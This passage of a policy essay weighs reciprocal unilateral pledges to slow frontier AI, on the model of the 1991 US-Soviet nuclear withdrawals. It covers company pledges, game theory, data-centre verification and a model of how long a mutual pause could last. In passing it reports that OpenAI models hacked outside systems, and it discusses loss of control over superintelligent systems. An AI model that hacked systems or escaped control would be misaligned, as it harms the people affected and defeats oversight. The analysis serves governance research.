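GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also objected that companies could shift the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

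Companies also could not, for now, use the same loss figure as a common limit, because each measures loss on its own computer code. Outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures are falling, but not the figures themselves. Anthropic would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Anthropic's criticisms of loss are convincing, but its alternative, a set of three measures, would be harder to use without a negotiated text. Schelling advised rivals who lack such a text to choose simple limits that each side can recognise. With three measures, two companies could more easily do different things while each honestly believes that they have kept the same promise.

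### Has anyone matched a step?

| Step in 2026 | Who is bound | How long | Condition | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, 12 September | Anthropic | Indefinitely | None | The evaluators, though Anthropic has removed evidence from a published assessment |
| Pause in training and testing, September | OpenAI | A temporary pause | Followed a security failure | No outside checker known |
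| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies, "morally" | No known end date | None known | Outside evaluators and the companies' boards |
| Delay of a pretraining run, 30 November | Anthropic | At least six weeks | None concerning rivals | Embedded evaluators, if they report on it |
| Wait before using new models in research, 30 November | Anthropic | 14 days for each model, as an experiment | None concerning rivals | Embedded evaluators, if they report on it |
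| Limits on capability, 22 and 30 November | Nobody yet | Until safeguards are adequate | Companies must first adopt the limits | Not specified |

The clearest case of one company reciprocating another's step was the release of information that companies usually keep secret. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days later, saying that he was "responding in kind". The exchange fits the pattern Charles Osgood described, in which one side takes an unrequested step and the other follows with a similar one. But neither company gave up any progress, and both could use the exchange to show how far they had come.

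Anthropic's pledge on evaluators drew a partial response. Amodei says that the White House Accord, signed 17 days later, advocated similar steps across the industry. But a company that signs a one-page endorsement of outside evaluators has promised less than one that has begun working with them.

OpenAI responded to the pretraining delay with a proposal rather than a delay of its own. There is no public sign that Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese lab has delayed a training run in response. It is early to call this a refusal, because Amodei's announcement is only a few days old and even Gorbachev took eight days to reply to Bush.

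The US and Chinese governments have done less than the companies. In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could help both sides in an emergency, but it does not limit what either may build. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology.

### Should anyone move first?

Amodei wants to slow AI development but rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His main reason is that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on AI technology, but warns that China's compliance will be hard to verify. In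 his view, restraint that includes China therefore depends on verification, and until that exists American companies should slow down only as far as their lead allows.

The AI Futures Project would reverse the order. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show Beijing that the offer is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China.

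Roger Dearnaley, a reader of the LessWrong post, gave a rough numerical argument against stopping alone. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company builds the most powerful AI, but only 60 percent if a less careful one does. A careful company that stops by itself then makes the world more dangerous.

The argument assumes that rivals carry on regardless. Suppose instead that they stop too with probability *q*, and that a joint stop raises the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent, an invented figure. Stopping first is better when 0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) is greater than 0.80, which means *q* is above about 57 percent. Lifland's pause would be less risky because it ends if talks fail. If a failed pause left the chance of a good outcome at 75 percent instead of 60, pausing would be better whenever *q* was above 25 percent.

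So the disagreement is partly about how likely Beijing is to respond, and there is no precedent in AI from which to estimate that. It is also about how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence.

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary because his plan needs a longer lead than that. The lead is also shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for, so his plan seems to need some Chinese restraint too, unless export controls lengthen the lead.

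Other critics doubt that voluntary steps can survive competition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, but argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, which encourages others to race as well. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but not always. He supports binding rules, and wants American states to be free to pass their own, because companies' incentives do not match the public interest.

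Some evidence supports this concern. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, although Altman also said that it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This does not prove that the pledges of 30 November will fail. Anthropic's delay has not ended, so nobody knows whether the company will keep its word if a competitor pulls ahead.

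### What a company can promise

Bush and Gorbachev could order their own armed forces to carry out what they announced, but Amodei can direct only Anthropic. If Anthropic's delay works as intended, the most immediate effect may be that OpenAI or Google takes the lead. A government that restrained every developer in its territory would leave their relative positions largely unchanged.

Companies are also less free than governments to coordinate. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. This gives companies a reason to prefer separate announcements, which look less like a deal, but it may also make them wary of stating what they expect in return.

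A company's promise is weak evidence of what its government will do. Chinese officials who read about Anthropic's delay could see it as a sign of American caution, or as one firm's decision about its own product, taken two months after the White House had told the industry to press ahead. The second reading would give them no reason to hold back their own laboratories. If the purpose of moving first is to show Beijing that the United States is serious, the American government would have to make a promise of its own or turn the companies' promises into law.

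## Do the conditions of 1991 hold for frontier AI?

An American promise to slow AI development would require more of both sides than the 1991 exchange did. Bush and Gorbachev mostly gave up weapons that their own planners could hardly use anymore. AI companies and both governments want stronger models and are spending heavily to get them.

### What would each side give up?

In 1991 many naval officers thought their nuclear weapons weren't worth the trouble, but it would be hard to find a military customer who says that about AI. The US Defense Department adopted an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026. Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) points out that American AI companies have become central to national security work, despite a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence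 and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists, puts investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the whole Manhattan Project.

Some of the people who build frontier AI have doubts. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement in which they ask for tools to pace automated AI development deliberately, though they did not ask their employers to slow down now.

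Rivals have usually matched restraint when their own programmes had levelled off, whereas AI development is speeding up as AI does more of the research. Suppose two developers start equal and some measure of their strength doubles every year. If one pauses for six months while the other continues, it ends up with about 71 percent of its rival's strength. If the measure doubles every six months, the same pause leaves it with half. A developer that pauses alone for a fixed period therefore falls further behind as progress accelerates, which is also when the case for pausing is strongest. If both pause, neither falls behind, so faster growth mainly increases how much a developer loses by pausing first if its rival does not follow.

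### Who could order the work to stop?

Bush commanded the forces whose weapons he withdrew, but no president owns the leading AI models. The specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists concluded that this limits the government's direct influence over how companies develop these models.

A president could act at once on the government's own AI projects and purchases, and could tell the Commerce Department to tighten export controls. The president could also demand information from developers. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make them report on their largest training runs. His order did not require them to stop their work, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

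An order to stop training would probably need a new law. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A president who ordered private data centres to shut down would face the same objection, unless a statute clearly allowed the order. Amodei wants Congress to let the government block dangerous models, which suggests he thinks the government has no reliable way to do so now. Leicht thought in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

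Voluntary restraint would be quicker, and a president could help or hinder it. Leicht notes an argument that the president could use competition law to stop companies coordinating a slowdown. But the Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, with some protection from competition suits, though nobody has tested whether an AI slowdown would qualify. A president who persuaded every leading developer to make the same pledge would come close to what Bush did by command. But Leicht thinks a single major defector would leave almost as much risk as before.

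Beijing faces fewer legal obstacles than Washington. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, and the largest firms lost most of their business within months. A Chinese leader could probably stop a training run in days. But outsiders would have less reason to believe it had stopped than they would in the United States, where lawsuits, journalists and talkative employees would show whether companies were obeying.

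### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Bush had signed START with Gorbachev two months before his broadcast and wanted him to stay in power. Relations between the United States and China are calmer than during the trade war of 2025, but neither government is trying to help the other survive politically.

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents among the results. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months and that American officials complained that China was delivering too few rare earths.

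Neither Trump nor Xi offered to slow AI development at their summit. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave AI regulation as it was. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering".

The American and Chinese governments described their new dialogue differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, calls it an AI dialogue. The difference is harmless in the name of a dialogue, but in a pair of pledges it could affect which systems each side thought it had promised to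 limit, much as "central storage" meant different things in Washington and Moscow.

On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said an AI dialogue with China had begun. Eight days later, a new American rule took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to chips they could not import. Any American invitation to slow down would now come from a government that was already trying to slow Chinese developers without their consent.

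Chinese state media had made that accusation before the rule existed. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China. *GT Economic Investigates* (Global Times, 2026) adds that the American companies calling for restraint were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. Those articles are partly propaganda, but the second makes a fair point, because an observer can reasonably doubt a call for restraint from a company that is accelerating.

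The AI talks also began inside the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first dialogue took place during the September round of economic consultations. This gives officials who already know each other a place to talk, but it also tempts them to trade AI restraint for tariff cuts or chip licences. Bush and Gorbachev kept their main cuts free of such bargaining.

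An exchange is possible even when relations are poor. Kennedy stopped atmospheric testing eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Moscow responded. Singer thinks Beijing's refusal reflects the present rivalry and may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. But a first mover would have to overcome more suspicion than Bush did, and so make a more convincing concession.

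### Restraint that never finishes

Destroying a warhead removes it permanently, whereas an AI developer that forgoes a training run must decide again next month whether to keep holding back. The run becomes more attractive as the developer waits, because new chips reach the market and its researchers have new ideas. By contrast, a Soviet general who had hidden a hundred nuclear shells in 1991 would still have had no more than a hundred in 2001, and they would have been ten years older.

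The halt in nuclear testing is a closer precedent for AI restraint than the withdrawal of warheads because it also requires governments to keep refraining. The United States and Russia have not tested for over three decades, partly because simulations met most of their needs. AI developers have no such substitute for a large training run, although they can learn a good deal from small ones.

Some of what AI companies own resembles a weapons stockpile. A company can lock away a finished model or delete its weights in a single act, much like retiring a missile. But the people who trained the model would still know how to make another, and nobody can recall weights that a company has published.

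### Where the comparison is strongest

Few parties can build frontier models. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) expected that only rich states with control over AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could build superintelligence. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AI with general human abilities, but most of them probably could not pay for a frontier training run today. Restraint by two governments and perhaps a dozen companies could therefore cover most frontier development for a time.

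Fear of losing control is the best reason to take 1991 as a guide. Moscow feared losing control of its own warheads, so it gained from bringing them home whatever Washington did. A developer that cannot predict how its own model will behave has a similar reason to hold back, and so does its government. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that no state wants even its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system.

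The danger was easier to see in 1991 than it is with AI. Both governments watched the August coup, and anyone could understand the risk of nuclear warheads in a country that was falling apart. AI has had alarming incidents, but the best-known ones happened at American companies, and experts still disagree about what they mean. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist who wrote a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, warns that AI may never have its "Hiroshima moment", and that governments may not recognise a breakthrough when it comes.

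There is also little time to negotiate, just as there was little time after the 1991 coup. With separate pledges, the United States and China would not have to agree on how many American training runs equal one Chinese concession.

### Does a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman offer the strongest argument that both governments should want restraint. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

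One danger of racing to build superintelligence is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The racing state could avoid this only if its rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. But a rival that did not understand the stakes would give the state no reason to race, and a project that large could hardly be kept secret. If the rival thought it could win, the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

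If the state avoids war, it may still lose control of the system. A lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. If the state does keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

They conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. Their illustration gives a state these results:

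| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better on average when 10*q* is greater than 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which is true when *q* is above about 11 percent. On those figures, restraint is worth trying even with a deeply distrusted rival.

The threshold depends heavily on the score of zero for being left behind. They themselves assume that a state left behind would be at its rival's mercy, which they call a worst case. If that outcome scores −20 and the other figures stay the same, *q* must be above about 72 percent. The score of 2 for winning alone matters even more. A leader who trusts his engineers to control the system might put it at 12, and then racing is better whatever the rival does. The rivals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the argument for restraint would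 fail.

Another of their examples shows how easily the result changes. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if Washington doesn't. If Washington considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead unless it is more than 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman reply that racing also risks war. Adding an invented 15 percent chance of war raises the total risk of racing to 23.5 percent, making restraint the better choice. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's research, partly because leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

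The argument is therefore most persuasive to a leader who thinks that superintelligence is both near and hard to control. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", accepting that the winner gains a decisive advantage but ignoring the danger of losing control. A government that expects only gradual gains from AI has no reason to dispute the argument, because Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but the companies that now use AI models to automate AI research also sell those models to the public.

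China may not be racing at all. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be, and they cite the view that American companies and officials created most of the story of a race. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd behaviour for a government in a race, though the November rule tightened them again. If they are right about China, Beijing could promise not to race without sacrificing much, and American officials who believe in the race would give it little credit for doing so.

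Even if the self-defeating race argument is sound, it doesn't fully support the 1991 method. Katzke and Futerman call a public statement a fairly weak commitment, and think no realistic promise between states can outweigh the temptation to break it when survival is at stake. They want an agreement with verification, though it could be far from perfect. By their reasoning, paired pledges suit smaller steps, which a state could survive taking even if the other side didn't reciprocate.

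### Critics of nuclear analogies

Many scholars think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI in general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and collects the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies do most AI development, progress is fast and uncertain, and people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Panda adds that inspectors know from physics roughly how much uranium or plutonium makes a bomb, but they have no way of knowing how much compute makes a dangerous model.

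Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even if the two cases are not closely alike. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and helps people avoid repeating failures. People also learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Her reply is a good defence of studying the history, but it gives no reason to expect a method that worked in 1991 to work again.

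The objections also apply to some nuclear models more than others. Much of the criticism she reports is aimed at proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the arms control precedents she names are treaties. Paired pledges need no agency and no common definition of a dangerous amount of compute. But the objections about private ownership and detection apply more strongly to them, because they have no inspectors to compensate. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting doubted that anyone could build a full AI equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system, but several thought voluntary commitments and small areas of agreement were a plausible start.

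An American first mover could repeat a failure described in Hatz's review. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, the Soviet Union refused because the plan seemed designed to preserve the American lead. They think rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. An equal freeze on frontier training today would lock in the American advantage over China.

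Sharing safety methods would avoid this objection. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Hatz cites Ding's finding that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology took close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Washington could unilaterally publish a general method for controlling AI, but helping Beijing apply it would be harder.

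### Which AI work resembles the weapons of 1991?

The ground-launched weapons of 1991 were expensive and dangerous to keep and of little use to their owners. A few kinds of AI work nearly fit that description, but the most important kinds do not.

| AI work | Value to its owner | Danger to its owner | Likeness to the weapons of 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Low for a state with secure forces | Extreme | Close |
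| Building skills that help people make biological weapons | Low for a company | High | Close, but hard to separate from medical skills |
| Letting AI improve AI with little human oversight | High | High, if the fears are right | Partial: closer to the naval weapons |
| Training larger general models | High | Disputed | Weak |
| Building data centres and selling everyday AI services | Very high | Low in itself | None |

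Automated launch is the easiest to give up. Rendall and colleagues report that several governments have already offered assurances about it, but think a weaker nuclear state that is losing ground might still be tempted to automate. A pledge not to automate launch would be worthwhile but would not slow frontier AI at all.

Automated AI research is the most important case, because its developers both want it and fear it. OpenAI still plans to build an automated researcher, but promises to put human control first. Bush took tactical nuclear weapons off Navy ships but kept about half of them in storage. Developers might likewise accept a partial measure, such as a delay or closer supervision, well before they would accept a ban.

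Even the AI capabilities most like the weapons given up in 1991 are hard to isolate. The US Army could destroy its nuclear shells and keep the howitzers that fired them, but a developer cannot remove a dangerous skill from a general model as cleanly, because the knowledge that helps someone design a vaccine can also help someone design a disease.

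## How long could paired AI pledges last, and who could check them?

The United States and China could each find most of the other's largest AI data centres without permission. They would have much more trouble telling whether the chips inside were training a new model, which is what a pledge to slow frontier AI would usually restrict.

### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is easiest to recognise by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find AI facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers use as a standard unit of computing power. These chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chillers that few other buildings of that size have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind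 of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity use is another clue, since a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and a rival would need the local power company's records to see the pattern. A rival can instead use infrared satellites to look for the steady heat, but Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

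Sales records help show who owns the chips. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres covered sites holding only 15 percent of the chips, though it did not look for small data centres. If a state tried to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, outsiders could not be sure of finding it, although a site near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

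Anyone can test a model once a company releases it, but a company that releases nothing may still be training, as Anthropic's charts of its unreleased models showed.

Negotiators have often limited only what they could detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. By the same reasoning, rivals could check a pledge not to build very large new data centres more easily than a pledge not to train certain models in existing ones.

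### What they cannot see

The same chips can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model within a day, and the data center gives off much the same heat either way. Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists as a growing problem for anyone looking for hidden projects.

Research on better training methods is even harder to observe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need larger trials, which outsiders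 might notice.

A covert project would also need researchers. Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people could help advance the frontier, few enough for a rival to notice if many of the best changed jobs or stopped publishing. Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to discover a covert project. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could make a similar offer to foreign researchers, with asylum for their families, without their government's consent. This source of evidence will weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because a covert project will then employ fewer people who might talk.

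From SALT I to New START, arms control treaties also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors. A unilateral AI pledge contains no such promise unless the government making it adds one.

### How quickly could a paused programme restart?

A developer can resume a paused training run about as easily as the United States could have put its bombers back on alert in 1991. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can continue from the latest copy. If the chips, data and staff are still in place, resuming should take hours or days.

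| Restraint | What reversing it requires | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers taken off alert | Loading the weapons again | At least several hours |
| Naval weapons put in storage | Bringing ships home to reload | About three weeks |
| Warheads dismantled | Reassembling them or making new ones | Probably years |
| Training run paused, chips in place | Reassigning chips and loading a saved copy | Hours or days |
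| Large data centre never built | Building it | About 4 to 12 months |

The warhead estimate is an inference from the fact that one plant in Texas both assembles and dismantles American nuclear weapons, and that the United States took until 2003 to dismantle those it gave up in 1991. The building times come from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), which notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build and that the fastest planned one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) centre will take twelve.

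Deleting a finished model seems closer to destroying a warhead, but the developer could not prove the deletion. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that ordinary training already produces many copies on many chips, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

### Showing restraint to a rival

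A state that wants others to believe its promise can show them some of what they could not otherwise see. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) describes how such demonstrative verification could work. The state makes a clear public commitment, publishes a procedure for proving its compliance, and carries out that procedure where anyone can watch, for example with commercial satellites. A rival cannot block the demonstration by refusing to take part.

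In their most detailed example, a state promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of its 300 silos. It publishes the locations of all 300 and draws up a secret list of 200 empty ones. It also publishes a hash of each entry on the list, a string of characters computed from that entry. The hash does not reveal which silo the entry names, but it would no longer match if the state changed the entry later. Every six months a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, selects an entry. The state then opens that silo to satellites or films it live, before it would have time to remove a missile.

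If the state secretly kept 150 missiles and listed 50 loaded silos as empty, each draw would have a 25 percent chance of exposing it. After four draws the chance would be 68 percent.

Patton and Podvig also suggest placing heavy barriers with radar reflectors in front of nuclear storage bunkers, so that satellites could detect whether anyone had moved the barriers. This might have made Russia's promise of "central storage" easier to judge, since Moscow would have had to point out the bunkers. Patton and Podvig propose field experiments to test these methods. They also think that a country's general openness matters. American military planning and purchasing are so visible that outsiders can be certain American surface ships no longer carry nuclear weapons, but they are less sure about Russian ships.

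An AI developer could use the silo method for data centres. It could publish a list of its sites, commit to a hidden list of those it had switched off, and let a lottery choose which one to show. Infrared images could show whether the building was still hot, and live video could show that the chips had no power. This would prove that certain chips were idle on a certain day, but not that the developer had no other chips.

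Switching off chips is also an expensive way to show restraint, because a developer that pauses training will usually want to go on serving customers and doing safety research. Its data centres will keep running and giving off heat, so it would have to show what the chips were doing. It could publish hashes of its training records every week and later open a random selection of the records to outside evaluators, who could use the hashes to check whether anyone had altered them. The evaluators still could not tell whether the records were complete, and a rival government might not trust evaluators that the developer had chosen.

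A state that shows it has kept its promise may not convince its rival at first. Bidgood and Revill still advise showing this publicly, even if the rival neither reciprocates nor believes it.

### Gan's model of a mutual pause

How long a pledge can last depends partly on the response window, which is the time a restrained party has to react between a rival secretly resuming and gaining a decisive lead. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran similarly aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond.

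Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the response window for AI. In the example, a follower is six months behind a leader. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's discoveries. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader and must rely mainly on its own, slower research.

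If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, its catch-up time *T* in months is:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of that learning to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If δ is about 13 percent and *u* is 3.9, *T* is about 12 months. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the other figures to fit those judgements rather than from measurements.

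If both countries pause but keep adding chips, the gap between their models stays the same while their compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. On those assumptions, a follower that began cheating one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. The leader would have less time to respond, even though its visible lead had not changed.

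Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for pausing together, 1.0 for an open race, and 3.2 for a secret advance that the other side does not answer in time. A cheater whose rival catches it in time ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught in time is *c*, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *c*) + 1.0*c* on average. That is less than 2.5 when *c* is above about 32 percent, so on these values monitoring would need to exceed that rate to deter cheating.

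If monitors make an average of *m* discoveries a month, their chance of catching a cheater within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32 percent, *m* times *w* must be at least 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring, which Gan assumes costs each country 27*m*. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. This limits *m* to 0.0556, so the window must be at least 6.9 months to reach 32 percent.

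| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring cost for each country | Value of pausing after that cost | Better than a race, at 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.9 months by month 18.9, after which the two countries would no longer choose to pay for the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, they would support the agreement until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a new cheater to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would need a window of 13.8 months, and the window is never that long.

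The end date also depends on other assumptions. The agreement lasts only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its own programme, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. It lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also do the same amount of safety research and can verify it. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, the two countries could sustain an agreement only with cheaper monitoring.

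### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the main national values in the game. The example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If growing compute shortens that time as well, the agreement may end at month 12.4.

The model may be wrong to assume that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. The model also assumes that discoveries are always true and public. It counts only the money spent on monitoring, which leaves out the risk, raised by Coe and Vaynman, that inspectors will learn secrets that help them attack or outbuild their hosts.

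Deterrence in the model also offers little protection. It makes cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require about 5.2 from each country, more than three times what it would be willing to give.

The most reliable result is that the response window shrinks as compute grows, even if both sides keep their promises. This result depends much less than the dates do on the invented national values.

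### Pledges without paid monitoring

A 1991-style exchange has no jointly funded monitoring. In Gan's game, if nobody could discover cheating, each country would do better by advancing, whatever the other did, and the pause would not begin. But governments already spy on each other, and a pledge could last as long as their ordinary intelligence gathering was good enough to detect cheating.

If American intelligence had about a 4 percent chance each month of discovering a secret Chinese advance, it would need a window of 9.6 months to deter cheating, on Gan's other assumptions. The 4 percent is an invented figure. The window would be that long only until about month 8. With a 3 percent chance, American intelligence would need 12.8 months, and the pledge would not deter cheating even at the start. The real chance probably depends on how China cheated, since intelligence agencies would be far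 more likely to notice a huge new data centre than a change in how an existing one was used.

Unmonitored pledges should therefore normally end sooner than monitored ones, unless the rival has its own reasons to hold back. Gan's value of 3.2 for a successful secret advance includes a 20 percent chance that it ends in catastrophe. If the rival's leaders put that chance above 34 percent, they would value the advance at less than 2.5 and prefer to keep pausing even if nobody was watching. Moscow's wish to recover its own warheads had a similar effect in 1991.

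But fear of a race can also weaken a pledge. A country that thinks a race would be disastrous may not restart when it discovers cheating, and a rival that expects this has less reason to comply. Gan tests a much riskier version of the game, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. In this version, the threat to restart is not believable for the first six months. Monitored cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, and it starts working because safety research has by then made a race less dangerous.

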